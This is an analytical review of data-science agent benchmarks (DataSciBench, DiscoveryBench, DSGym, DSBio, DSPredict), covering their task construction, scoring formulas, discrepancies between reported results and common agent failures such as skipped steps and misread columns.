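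### Why o1-mini did badly

o1-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, did surprisingly badly in 2025, with a success rate of 29.77%, less than half of GPT-4o's. Zhang and colleagues found that it usually split a task into sensible parts but then failed to export the results, saved the wrong data or called library functions that do not exist. They conclude that a model that reasons well may still fail to follow detailed instructions or use its tools properly.

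DataSciBench's error analysis also describes code that refers to invented column names. In one case, an unnamed model was given a file with columns X, Y, ff, ft, tt and tf and asked to predict the last four from the first two. Its code tried to separate out a column called "target", which did not exist, and crashed. Printing the first rows of the file would have prevented the error.

The four printed failures by o1-mini also all involve data cleaning. In one, the task was to apply K-means clustering, a standard way of sorting data into groups. The model removed missing values, duplicates and outliers, then returned the cleaned table without clustering it. In two others, it returned cleaned data without drawing the required plot. In the fourth, its code included the plot after a long round of unrequested cleaning, but did not import the libraries.

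The cleaning steps in these examples handle missing values, outliers, duplicates and then date formats, closely following the benchmark's own definition of the cleaning task. The scaffold may have labelled the first step as cleaning and supplied general advice on how to do it, and o1-mini may then have followed that advice too literally. If so, the low score is partly due to using this model with this scaffold. The printed examples aren't enough to tell whether this happened, so settling it would require running o1-mini with a plainer scaffold.

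### How much of the score is coding skill?

Zhang and colleagues compared the models' DataSciBench scores with their scores on LiveCodeBench, which uses problems from programming contests, and BigCodeBench, another coding test. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.853 with LiveCodeBench and 0.823 with BigCodeBench. Zhang and colleagues say these high correlations validate their method, and that differences in some models' rankings reveal skills specific to data science.

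The correlations suggest that the scores are not mostly noise. But discriminant validity would require DataSciBench scores to agree more closely with other tests of data analysis than with coding tests, and the paper gives no correlation with another data-science benchmark to compare. Contest problems involve no data files, cleaning or charts, so if scores on them predict DataSciBench scores this well, a large part of what DataSciBench measures may be general skill at writing Python.

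The figure for BigCodeBench is even weaker evidence, because three quarters of DataSciBench's prompts are adapted from that test. But this overlap cannot fully explain the result, since LiveCodeBench comes from different sources and has the higher Pearson correlation.

The wide range of models also raises these figures. Several of the 23 models scored below 5 and can hardly write working code in this scaffold, so they will do badly on any coding test. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is 0.673 with LiveCodeBench and 0.808 with BigCodeBench. DataSciBench's ranking is therefore closer to that of BigCodeBench, which supplied most of its prompts.

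Across the 23 models, the appendix's separate scores for the BigCodeBench prompts and the other 55 prompts have a Pearson correlation of 0.88. Models that do well on the adapted BigCodeBench tasks therefore generally do well on the longer prompts too. Two models can still differ in ways that would matter to a buyer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-Turbo are level on the BigCodeBench prompts, but Claude is 9 points behind on the others.

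There is also some evidence that DataSciBench scores depend on more than coding skill. In *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open general-purpose model, to test scientific hypotheses on real datasets. The model first learned from worked examples of multi-turn analyses, then practised in an environment that rewarded each turn in which it produced a verified piece of evidence, such as an inspected table or a fitted model. Its success rate on DataSciBench rose from 32.4% to 46.8% after the first stage and to 56.3% after the second.

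None of this training used contest programming, so the gain probably comes from better habits of analysis, such as inspecting the data and checking results before continuing. Some of it may also come from practice at working in a loop and submitting results in the required form. The data preparation score rose from 16.1 to 43.0, while the predictive modelling score rose only from 22.3 to 31.6. Since both require Python, a general improvement in coding would not obviously produce such an uneven gain.

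### Later results

The revised 2026 paper keeps the tasks and the formula but renames the scheme Intention-Function-Code. It adds two newer GLM models and DeepAnalyze-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model trained for data work. DeepAnalyze-8B scored 61.11, second to GPT-4o and within 4 points of it, but its score for model accuracy was much lower, at 33.33 against GPT-4o's 57.67. The figures are identical to those that its makers, Zhang, Fan and colleagues, published in 2025.

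Xu and colleagues retested DeepAnalyze-8B and got considerably lower results. They also ran several newer models, but report only the two main rates for these models, without the combined score.

| Model | Success rate (%) | Completion rate (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.6 | 76.6 | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 66.31 | 68.44 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GLM-4.6 | 66.22 | 44.46 | Zhang and colleagues, revised paper |
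| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.8 | 72.1 | Xu and colleagues |
| DeepAnalyze-8B, makers' run | 59.91 | 66.24 | Zhang, Fan and colleagues |
| DeepAnalyze-8B, later run | 46.8 | 57.3 | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.9 | 63.4 | Xu and colleagues |

The two success rates for DeepAnalyze-8B differ by 13 points, or 29 of the 222 prompts. Both rates correspond to a whole number of prompts (133 and 104), as they would if each team ran every prompt once instead of ten times. A single run is noisier, but chance alone should rarely produce a gap this large. The teams probably used different scaffolds, settings or versions of the checks, so differences of a few points between models in the table mean little when the results come from different teams.

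GPT-5 Mini's low success rate is also odd, because OpenAI released it more than a year after GPT-4o and it scored twice as high as GPT-4o on *DiscoveryBench* in the same experiments. Its completion rate is 17.5 points higher than its success rate, and o1-mini's completion rate is also higher than its success rate. Both models earned many points for individual steps but often missed something the full task required. Xu and colleagues don't show any failed runs, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 Mini also failed to export files.

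There seem to be no published DataSciBench scores for the strongest models of late 2026. *DSArena* (2026) gives an idea of how far the models with published scores trail the strongest ones. It ranks 12 current models as data-science agents by having people choose between the work of two agents at a time. Claude Opus 5 came first, winning 88.5% of its comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model in both *DSArena* and the table above, came eleventh and won 31.5%, although its completion rate on DataSciBench is higher than GPT-4o's.

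## How does DiscoveryBench turn a research finding into a task with a score?

A short program can check whether a file exists or whether a model's accuracy exceeds 0.9, as in DataSciBench. A research finding is a sentence, which is harder to check because two people can state the same finding in different words. Majumder and colleagues therefore treat every hypothesis in *DiscoveryBench* as a statement of the form "under context c, variables v have relationship r", so that a judge can compare the three parts separately. Each hypothesis must also be testable by running a program on the data.

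Majumder and colleagues turned a finding into a task by hiding one of its three parts and writing a question whose answer is the hidden part. In the college-degree task, the finding is that socioeconomic status has a larger effect for women than for men. They hid the relationship, so the agent has to find out how the two effects compare. They could instead have hidden a variable and asked which background factor affects degree completion more for women than for men, or hidden the context and asked for which group status matters more. The 239 test tasks are based on 144 distinct hypotheses, so many findings are used in more than one task.

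The line between context and variables is not always clear. One task concerns how urban land use affects the spread of introduced plants in Catalonia. Majumder and colleagues treat land use and plant type as the context, which leaves the invasion rate as the only variable. Many statisticians would count all three as variables. The choice affects the score, because an answer scores zero if its context doesn't match, however good the rest is.

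### Why a missing column makes a task harder

A finding often involves variables that the agent first has to derive from others. Majumder and colleagues represent these dependencies as a semantic tree, in which each variable branches into the variables it depends on. In their example, a galaxy's visibility depends on its distance from Earth and its colour, and its colour depends on its size and the density of its stars. If the dataset has a colour column, the agent can relate visibility to colour directly. Otherwise, it has to reach the same result through size and density. The data always include the variable at the top of the tree and those at the ends of its branches, but may omit the ones in between.

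Some of the real tasks come in an easy and a hard version that differ in this way. In one task about body mass index (BMI), the easy version's file has a BMI column, while the hard version's has only height and weight. Before starting the analysis in the hard version, the agent has to notice that BMI is missing, recall that it is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and convert the units if necessary. A mistake in the conversion produces no error message and carries through to every later step, much like GPT-4o's miscount of voters in Excelstan. The agent also has more possibilities to search, because it could use height and weight in many ways unrelated to BMI.

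Nobody knows the full tree behind a real dataset, so for the real tasks Majumder and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of steps in their own analysis. An agent may find a shorter route to the answer. DiscoveryBench scores only the final hypothesis because several routes can lead to it.

### The 264 real tasks

Majumder and colleagues made the real tasks by repeating published research in sociology, economics, biology, engineering, the humanities (largely archaeology) and meta-science, which studies research itself. In one approach, they started with public datasets, such as the US National Longitudinal Surveys, which follow the same people for many years. They looked for papers that described an analysis of such data in enough detail to repeat, then tried to reproduce it in Python. Each paper based on the surveys took 15 to 40 person-hours. Work with data from the Global Biodiversity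 Information Facility, which records where species occur, took up to 90 person-hours because it needed specialist knowledge and tools. About 30% of the attempts failed.

The other approach started from published code. Of 785 entries in the research repository Zenodo, over 85% had missing code, code that was hard to translate into Python, or data that was not open. Majumder and colleagues shortlisted 14 candidates, and only three passed all their checks.

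The benchmark is small and somewhat lopsided because repeating published analyses takes so much work. Majumder and colleagues left out forecasting, simulation and some specialised modelling because these took too long to repeat, which excluded more of the natural sciences than of the social sciences. The biology tasks come from two papers and the engineering tasks from one. Repeating the analyses also turned up hypotheses that the data supported but the papers had not reported. The team added these to the benchmark, so a model could not have learned every answer from the original papers.

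For each task, the agent receives the data files, a description of the dataset and its columns, and the question. Of the 264 tasks, 114 need more than one file, and some need six. Majumder and colleagues expect tasks with several files to be harder, but this depends on what the files contain. *Agentics 2.0* (Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse, 2026), an IBM paper about a framework for building agents, lists the sizes of the test files. One set of World Bank tasks has six files with two rows and two columns each. The raw file from the longitudinal surveys has 12,686 rows and 62 columns, and a survey of software projects has 276 rows but 214 columns. An agent that has to find a hidden variable has far more candidates in either survey file than in the World Bank files.

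### The 903 synthetic tasks

For the synthetic tasks, Majumder and colleagues instead started with a hypothesis and made data to fit it. A language model first listed 48 subject areas, such as ancient architecture. For each area, it received a type of analysis from real research and wrote a hypothesis with a target variable. It then invented the variables that the target depends on and wrote a line of code to compute the target from them. It built a semantic tree by repeating this step for the new variables. It also added columns unrelated to the hypothesis as distractors.

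A program then generated the data, starting at the ends of the branches and working up the tree. In a tree like the one for galaxies, it would draw random values for size, density and distance, compute colour from size and density, and then compute visibility from colour and distance. Finally, it added noise and deleted some values to imitate the flaws of real data. Majumder and colleagues removed different columns from the middle of the tree to create tasks at four levels of difficulty.

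The reference answer to a synthetic task is true of its data by construction, apart from the noise. A real finding also depends on the researchers' choices, such as which outliers to drop, and another careful analyst might choose differently. However, the formula behind a synthetic task is written by a language model, so it may be tidier than real relationships and may not hold in the real world.

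### The hypothesis match score

The 2024 preprint of *DiscoveryBench* and the version published at ICLR 2025 define the hypothesis match score (HMS) differently. In the preprint, GPT-4 acts as the judge and first splits the agent's answer and the reference answer into sub-hypotheses, each with its own context, variables and relationship. It pairs sub-hypotheses whose contexts mean the same thing. The score is then

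HMS = 100 × context F1 × average of (variable F1 × relationship score)

where the average runs over the matched pairs. F1 is a standard measure that combines precision (P), the share of the agent's items that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the reference items that the agent found. It equals 2PR / (P + R). The relationship score is 1 for the same relationship, 0.5 for one that is correct but more general, and 0 for anything else.

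One of the preprint's examples is a hypothesis made up of two sub-hypotheses. A product's popularity rises in proportion to age among men under 20, and falls with age among men over 40. If an agent answers only that popularity is related to age among men under 20, its only sub-hypothesis matches one of the two in the reference, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the context F1 is 0.667.

For the matched pair, the reference lists three variables: gender, age and popularity. Suppose the judge credits the agent with only age and popularity. Precision is again 1, recall is 0.667 and the variable F1 is 0.8. "Related to" is correct but more general than "proportional to", so the relationship score is 0.5. The result is 100 × 0.667 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 26.7.

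A plain average of the three parts would give 65.6. Multiplying gives a lower score because each part below 1 reduces the product, so an answer with 0.8 on each part scores 51. There is a good reason to multiply, which is that a false claim shouldn't earn points for having the right context and variables. The claim that socioeconomic status matters less for women than for men has both, but it is false. An average would give it 67 points, while the product gives it zero.

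Majumder and colleagues found that both factors of the score were above zero for only 44.2% of their best model's answers on the real tasks, so more than half of the answers scored zero. A low average on *DiscoveryBench* therefore comes from many complete misses and some partial matches, and doesn't mean that a typical answer is a quarter right.

For the ICLR version, Majumder and colleagues dropped the split into sub-hypotheses. The judge compares the two answers as wholes and scores the context 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. The answer about young men would score 40 if the judge accepted its context and 0 if not. The answer covers only one of the two groups, so the judge could reasonably decide either way.

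Majumder and colleagues also print three scored answers from their best agent without feedback. One question was when house sizes and daggers both declined significantly for the second time in an archaeological record. The agent answered the 10th century BCE and scored 100, as the reference answer is around 1000 BCE. Another question was which format teams use most often to document the requirements of machine-learning systems, after bootstrapping (estimating uncertainty by resampling the data). The agent correctly answered notebooks but scored 50, because the reference answer also includes a share of 46.504% with a confidence interval and the agent had skipped the bootstrapping.

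The third answer concerns the evolution of South American freshwater fish. The agent reported that species form faster where bodies lengthen faster, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²¹. According to the reference answer, there is no significant relationship once the analysis accounts for other factors. The agent had stopped at a simpler analysis and scored zero.

The score of zero for the fish seems right to me, since an analyst who made this mistake would publish a false finding. The 50 for the notebooks is more debatable. The question mentions bootstrapping, so the agent did skip something it was asked to do, but the question asks only for the name of a format. An agent can therefore lose half its points for leaving out details it had no clear reason to include.

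As with DSBench, the score does not depend on how the agent reached its answer. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), which adapts the tasks so that an agent works with a simulated researcher, therefore records the evidence and code separately from the match score. Majumder and colleagues argue that checking the final answer is enough because the reference answers are so specific that an agent is very unlikely to reach one by chance or by an invalid method. This is convincing for a figure such as the 0.4995 in the college-degree answer, but less so for the fish example, where the possible answers are roughly a positive relationship, a negative one or none, and an agent that guessed "none" could score well.

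### Results in 2024

The abstract of *DiscoveryBench* gives the best system a score of 25%. In the preprint, that score came from an agent using Reflexion, a scaffold that showed the agent its HMS after each attempt and let it try up to three times. A researcher wouldn't have this feedback, because computing the score requires already knowing the answer. Without this feedback, the best agent on the real tasks scored 16.3.

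Most of these scores are higher in the ICLR version. Each cell in the table gives the preprint's score on the real tasks, then the ICLR score.

| Scaffold | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (writes all its code in one go) | 15.5 / 20.9 | 16.3 / 19.3 | 12.1 / 18.9 |
| ReAct | 15.4 / 24.4 | 15.6 / 22.4 | 13.5 / 18.4 |
| DataVoyager (separate planner, coder, analyst and critic) | 15.4 / 20.8 | 13.9 / 20.4 | 11.5 / 11.6 |
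| Reflexion (sees its score between tries) | 24.5 / 24.6 | 19.5 / 23.1 | 22.5 / 22.5 |

In the revised figures, GPT-4o with ReAct scores 24.4 without any feedback, almost the same as Reflexion. The claim that the best system scores about 25% therefore holds in these figures even for an agent that gets no feedback. The new formula may explain part of the rise, but it cannot easily explain why Llama-3 gained 6.8 points with CodeGen while its Reflexion score stayed at exactly 22.5. Majumder and colleagues may therefore also have rerun some of the agents.

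The revision also changed the conclusion about the synthetic tasks. In the preprint, agents scored about as well on these as on the real tasks, which Majumder and colleagues took as a sign that the synthetic tasks capture the complexity of real work. In the ICLR version, GPT-4o with ReAct scores 24.4 on the real tasks and 11.6 on the synthetic ones. Majumder and colleagues now suggest that the two sets require different methods, such as linear regression in one and non-linear regression in the other.

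In the preprint, the best agent without feedback scored 55% on tasks involving correlation, 18% on those involving data selection or summary statistics, and 0% on those involving spatial analysis, ecological modelling or pollen dating. This order is plausible, but there is little evidence behind the highest and lowest scores, because correlation and spatial analysis are both among the rarer types in a chart in the ICLR version.

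The same caution applies to the results by field. The agent scored 25% in economics, 23% in sociology, 7% in engineering and 0% in biology. Majumder and colleagues attribute the low scores in biology and engineering to the advanced statistics those fields require. But the benchmark draws on two biology papers and one engineering paper, so the scores may reflect those particular studies more than the fields. The ICLR version repeats all four figures although its best agent scores 8 points higher overall, so the figures probably date from the earlier runs.

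Scores also fell as the reference analysis grew longer. They were highest for tasks with fewer than 10 steps and already much lower for those with 10 to 20. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 5 steps without a mistake 59% of the time, but 15 steps only 21% of the time. But longer analyses also tend to use harder methods, so length may not be the only cause.

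Some of the failures came from a lack of background knowledge. Majumder and colleagues gave DataVoyager with GPT-4 extra information about archaeology for the archaeology tasks. In the ICLR version of the paper, its score rose from 9.9% without this knowledge to 25.4% with it. The preprint gives the second figure as 17.5% and mistakenly swaps the "with" and "without" labels. The 15-point gain in the ICLR version is larger than the difference between any two scaffolds in the table. It suggests that the agent could do more of the statistics than its lower score implied but didn't know what to look for. *PersonaScienceBench* builds on this idea by giving the background knowledge to a simulated researcher, who can comment on the agent's plan and results.

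### Scores since 2024

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of newer results. It is a collection of 11 benchmarks for research assistants from the Allen Institute for AI, which also led the work on *DiscoveryBench*. The best agent on DiscoveryBench's 239 test tasks, OpenAI's o3 with a ReAct scaffold, scored 33.7. In March 2026, Gliozzo and colleagues still cited this as the best score on the leaderboard.

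| Agent | HMS on real tasks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with ReAct | 13.2 | Bragg and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with ReAct | 23.2 | Bragg and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku with ReAct | 24.3 | Bragg and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.3 | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-5 with ReAct | 30.5 | Bragg and colleagues |
| o3 with ReAct | 33.7 | Bragg and colleagues |
| Intern-S1-Pro, a very large open model for science | 34.7 | Xu and colleagues |
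| SciDisco-14B | 35.2 | Xu and colleagues |
| Agentics 2.0 (186 of the 239 tasks) | 37.27 | Gliozzo and colleagues |

The size of this gain depends on which earlier score it is measured from. GPT-4o with ReAct scored 15.4 in the preprint, 24.4 in the ICLR version and 13.2 in AstaBench. Gliozzo and colleagues used AstaBench's scoring procedure and describe a judge that splits answers into sub-hypotheses, as in the preprint. If AstaBench kept the preprint's formula, the best baseline for its scores is the preprint's 16.3, and the record had roughly doubled by late 2025. Measured from the ICLR version's 24.4, the gain is only 9 points. Comparing models within AstaBench avoids this problem, and o3 scores 20 points higher than GPT-4o there.

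Most of the other differences in the table are too small to interpret. Bragg and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of about 5 points either way for the stronger agents, so o3 and GPT-5 may be equally good. The true intervals are probably wider, because many tasks share a hypothesis or a dataset. Xu and colleagues also used a different judge (GPT-5 Mini) from Gliozzo and colleagues (GPT-4o).

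The score of 37.27 also needs adjusting because Gliozzo and colleagues left out 53 tasks, including one whole problem set. To match o3's 33.7 on the full test, their agent would need to average about 21 on the missing tasks. An agent at this level could easily do that unless those tasks are unusually hard.

The scaffold can matter more than the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.9 with ReAct and 24.7 with Smolagents Coder, a scaffold in which the model acts by writing code. Bragg and colleagues found that weaker models in ReAct often take extra steps or get stuck in loops, which may explain the low ReAct score. Training also helps. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to create SciDisco-14B, raising its *DiscoveryBench* score from 20.0 to 35.2.

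Gliozzo and colleagues also tested an agent that ran no code. It read the tables in batches, noted anything relevant and combined its notes into an answer. On five of the datasets, including the archaeology and plant data, it did well or was competitive with agents that could run code. It solved nothing in three sets of survey tasks whose files have 8,773 to 12,686 rows. So a model can get a fair score on part of the benchmark by reading the tables closely, without fitting a statistical model.

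In their results, agents did best when the question hid the context and worst when it hid a variable. In 2024, Majumder and colleagues had found that questions about relationships were the easiest. In their answers, however, agents most often got the relationship wrong, and they scored higher on contexts and variables. An agent can lose points on the relationship by doing the wrong analysis, as with the fish, or by stating a correct result too generally, as with the notebooks.

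How to interpret the scores depends on which of these is more common. Bragg and colleagues call data analysis a major unsolved challenge because the best agent reached only 34%. If most of the lost points come from wrong analyses, they are right, at least about 2025 agents. But there seems to be no published human score for *DiscoveryBench*. If a competent analyst would often get 50 for an answer like the one about notebooks, the practical maximum is well below 100.

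There is some evidence for such a limit. GPT-5 beat o3 by 25 points on another AstaBench test, in which agents set up and run machine-learning experiments, but scored 3 points lower on *DiscoveryBench*. With ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than the older and smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Better general coding ability doesn't seem to raise the score much. The strongest models of late 2026 don't seem to have published scores yet. Before testing them, it would help to have researchers in each field answer the same questions from the same files, because their score would show how close to 100 an agent could be expected to get.

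## What does DSGym standardise, and what new tasks does it add?

Published scores for GPT-4o with ReAct on *DiscoveryBench* range from 13.2 to 24.4, probably in part because different teams ran and scored the agent differently. Nie and colleagues built DSGym to remove such differences. It consists of a software framework that runs and scores agents on any task in a suitable format, and a collection of tasks called DSGym-Tasks. Researchers can run their own tasks and scaffolds in the framework, so a DSGym score is hard to interpret without the names of the task set and the scaffold.

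### How a run works

DSGym stores each task as a record containing the data files, the prompt, the scoring metric and metadata. For the question about the mean Titanic fare, the data file would be test_ave.csv, the prompt would contain the question and its rounding and format rules, and the metric would be an exact match.

DSGym runs each attempt in a fresh container with read-only data and scores it in a separate process. The Python session runs in a Jupyter kernel, the program that executes code in a notebook. In each turn, the model writes its reasoning and a block of Python that performs a single step. The run ends when the model gives a final answer. In a prediction task, it must first save its predictions in submission.csv. The prompts prohibit plots because the model cannot view them, so it has to spot outliers and odd distributions from printed numbers.

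Nie and colleagues ran their own tests with a simple CodeAct-style scaffold, in which the agent acts only by writing code, and turned off extra tools such as web search. On the Kaggle tasks, an agent had ten hours in total and two hours for any one piece of code.

DSGym uses one scaffold for every model, which makes the comparison more even, but the scores still depend on that scaffold. In DSGym, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 31.75% of the hard DABStep questions correctly. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work* (2026) reports that a Hugging Face entry with the same model scored 19.8% on DABStep's public leaderboard. This 12-point gap is larger than the gap between any two models ranked next to each other in DSGym's results on these questions.

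### What the collection contains

| Task set | Tasks | Content |
|---|---|---|
| DAEval, cleaned | 181 | Questions about CSV files |
| QRData, cleaned | 251 | Statistics and causal reasoning |
| DABStep | 450 | Questions about payment data |
| DSBio (new) | 90 | Questions about data from biology papers |
| MLE-bench Lite | 22 | Kaggle competitions that OpenAI selected |
| DSPredict-Easy (new) | 38 | Mostly practice competitions on Kaggle |
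| DSPredict-Hard (new) | 54 | Kaggle competitions with varied kinds of data |

The first four sets contain the 972 analysis tasks, and the last three contain the 114 prediction tasks. (The figures of 181 and 251 were calculated from the published percentages and the total.) Nie and colleagues cleaned the older sets by removing faulty questions and questions that models could answer without the files.

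DABStep supplies 450 of the 972 analysis tasks, and all of them use the same data from the payments company Adyen: 138,236 transactions, a table of fee rules and a manual, among other files. Many of the questions are variants of a smaller number of core questions, with a different merchant, month or threshold. The hard ones need no unusual code, but an agent that relies on the column names and skips the manual gets a plausible wrong number. An average over all the analysis tasks would therefore depend heavily on how well a model applies one company's fee rules. DSGym avoids this by reporting results for each set of tasks separately.

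DSGym's collection doesn't include DSBench, DataSciBench or DiscoveryBench, so it can't yet show how much scores on those three would change under a common scaffold. Nie and colleagues present DSGym as a testbed that others can extend, but their ICML 2026 version still has only the two new suites from January, DSBio and DSPredict.

### How experts made the biology questions

DSBio draws on published studies of subjects such as newborns' lungs, breast tissue and the human intestine. Nie and colleagues mention eight papers, but all 90 questions come from the seven listed in their appendix. Most questions use single-cell data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. The rest concern genetics or spatial transcriptomics, which maps where in a tissue genes are active.

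Some questions require the agent to reproduce a finding from a paper. Nie and colleagues used a finding only if it was a definite number or fact that the agent could compute from the data without looking at a figure. For other questions, an expert explored the dataset in a notebook and devised a further analysis. The experts favoured analyses that require statistical modelling or several datasets, and avoided those that a specialised package would mostly do by itself.

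The expert who writes a question also writes a full solution. A second expert then tries to solve it using only the prompt and the data. If their answers match and the analysis is demanding enough, the question enters the benchmark. Otherwise, the experts discard it or revise it and review it again until they agree.

This is a better check than reading a finished solution because it tests whether the prompt gives another person enough information to reach the same answer. It is less convincing for questions that needed several rounds, since by then the second expert may have learned what the first had in mind.

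The need for a single right answer also limits what DSBio tests. The question about groups of genes, whose answer is 19, specifies the correlation measure, the number of genes to include and the height at which to cut the clustering tree. A biologist would normally choose all three. DSBio therefore mostly tests whether an agent can carry out a specified analysis on unfamiliar data, and much less whether it would choose a sensible one. A few answers can also be guessed. One question offers four percentages to choose from, so a random guess has a 25% chance of being right.

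### How the Kaggle tasks were chosen

For DSPredict, Nie and colleagues wrote a program that found 276 past Kaggle competitions still accepting submissions. They kept those with a clear task, a leaderboard, a CSV submission format and less than 15 GB of data, and removed most of those already in MLE-bench Lite. The hard set has 54 competitions, with tasks such as identifying whales from photographs, predicting earthquakes in a laboratory and estimating how drugs affect individual cells. The easy set has 36 competitions from Kaggle's Playground Series and two well-known beginners' competitions, Titanic and House Prices.

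The hard set includes some beginners' exercises, such as recognising handwritten digits and predicting house prices for one of Kaggle's online courses. Another six of its 54 tasks involve predicting the results of US college basketball tournaments held between 2018 and 2025. These results are widely published, so a model trained after a tournament may reproduce them from its training data instead of predicting them.

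The benchmark measures how often the agent submits a valid file, how often it beats the median entry and how often it places high enough for a medal. Kaggle's medal cutoffs depend on how many teams took part. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% with fewer than 250 teams, but in the top 10% with 1,000 or more. For the easy set, Nie and colleagues report the average leaderboard percentile instead of medals.

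### Results in January 2026

The table gives percentages for six of the models that Nie and colleagues tested. The last three columns refer to DSPredict-Hard.

| Model | DSBio | DABStep hard | MLE-bench Lite, medals | Valid file | Above median | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 38.89 | 13.23 | 22.73 | 85.7 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 32.22 | 28.31 | 9.09 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
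| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.22 | 37.04 | 22.73 | 71.4 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.67 | 31.75 | 13.63 | 85.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 43.33 | 28.84 | 13.64 | 69.0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.00 | 21.96 | 13.64 | 76.2 | 7.1 | 2.4 |

Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, scored highest on DSBio, answering 39 of 90 questions correctly (43%), one more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so DSBio could hardly rank the strong models of the time. It did separate them from small general-purpose models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, which scored below 7%.

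On DSPredict-Hard, GPT-5.1 did best at high reasoning effort. It usually produced a valid file but seldom a competitive one. Its three rates correspond to 36, 6 and 2 out of 42 competitions, although the set contains 54.

The likely reason is that Nie and colleagues report results from Kaggle's private leaderboards. Kaggle normally scores entries on part of the test data for a public leaderboard and on the rest for a private one, which decides the final ranking. Permanent beginners' contests have no final ranking and so no private leaderboard. This explanation fits the easy set. Two of its 38 contests, Titanic and House Prices, are permanent, which leaves 36, and most of the set's rates are multiples of 1/36. At least five of the hard contests are also permanent, including the one on handwritten digits. The other seven missing contests may have lacked usable private scores for other reasons.

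With 42 contests, a medal rate of 4.8% means two medals, and a third would have raised it to 7.1%. At least one figure also seems to be a share of valid submissions instead of all 42 contests. GPT-5.1 without extra reasoning beat the median in 10.3% of cases, which matches 3 of its 29 valid submissions but no whole number of contests out of 42. Three out of 42 would be 7.1%, the same as its rate at medium effort.

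A similar problem affects the easy set, where the average percentile seems to leave out contests in which the agent failed to submit. Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply the percentile by the valid submission rate when they compare DSGym's results with their own in *AdaPRA*. This lowers GPT-5 from its published percentile of 53.5 to about 40, because it submitted valid files in only 75% of the contests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 submitted a valid file every time, so it stays at 49 and moves ahead of GPT-5.

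### Where the agents went wrong

To find out why agents fail, Nie and colleagues sampled failed runs from four models: 50 per model from the general questions in QRData and DAEval, and another 50 per model from DSBio. They assigned each run a main cause by hand. On the general questions, the agents mostly made mistakes in statistics or planning. On DSBio, 85% to 96% of failures were domain errors, meaning the agent misunderstood a concept, method or data structure that requires specialist knowledge.

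In one example, GPT-5.1 had to compare the activity of three genes in two types of breast cell, LHS and LASP. It selected the cells using the columns LHS_sub and LASP_sub, which record subtypes, instead of author_cell_type, which records the main cell type. It therefore compared the wrong groups and chose the wrong gene.

A biologist would be less likely to make this mistake, but an agent with no biological training could also have avoided it by checking the other columns more carefully. Some other domain errors depend on assumptions the question leaves unstated. One question asks about blood cells, but no cells in the file have that label. Qwen3-Coder substituted lymph node cells, while the reference answer uses spleen cells.

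Later work suggests another explanation for some of these failures. *OmicsBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 97 long bioinformatics tasks with 662 parts. The agents' main weakness was following their own habits instead of the instructions, most often by selecting results with their own criterion. One of the DSBio failures looks similar. Claude Sonnet 4 had to find genes specific to goblet cells in the ileum, a part of the small intestine. The question required a comparison with goblet cells elsewhere in the gut, but the model compared them with every other type of cell, a common way to identify a cell type. Nie and colleagues classify this as both a domain error and a failure to follow instructions, and more training in biology might not correct such a habit.

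### The sandbox or the model?

Some failures on the prediction tasks come from the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent works. Nie and colleagues sorted three models' runs on DSPredict-Hard by what held the agent back. One category covers time limits and libraries the agent could not install. Others cover code written for the wrong version of a library and low-effort methods.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran into time limits or missing libraries in 37 runs, more than the other two models. Nie and colleagues suggest that it wrote more sophisticated solutions but misjudged what the environment allowed. This may explain why it submitted fewer valid files than the older Claude Sonnet 4. If there was one run per competition, the model's valid submission rate implies that at least 13 of the 37 runs still produced a valid file. The sandbox can therefore lower the quality of a submission without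 preventing it.

The two causes can combine, as they did when GPT-5.1 predicted eleven identical cars for every street photograph. The model needed the missing library, OpenCV, to count separate shapes in mask images, which mark regions of each photograph. It checked whether two simpler measures, the masks' total area and their number of distinct pixel values, could predict the number of cars, but both correlations were close to zero. It then gave every car the median position and angle from the training data, and its submission beat only 4.57% of the entries.

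The missing library explains the agent's first setback but not its final submission. The agent could still read the masks, since it later analysed their pixels, and SciPy, a standard scientific library, can also count connected shapes. Its prompt included an instruction to try more advanced methods if simple ones were not good enough.

GPT-5.1 made a similar choice in a DSBio task. It tried to fit a statistical model to each of 2,000 genes, ran out of time and answered with the first gene on its list. The reference solution computed the required variances directly and finished within the limit.

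Nie and colleagues call this tendency simplicity bias, meaning that agents accept the first workable result. But a simple method can also be a sound choice. When GPT-5.1 had to forecast visits to about 145,000 Wikipedia pages, it compared several simple rules on past data and chose the one with the lowest error, the median of the last 30 days. Nie and colleagues call this method low-effort, but it beat 51% of the entries.

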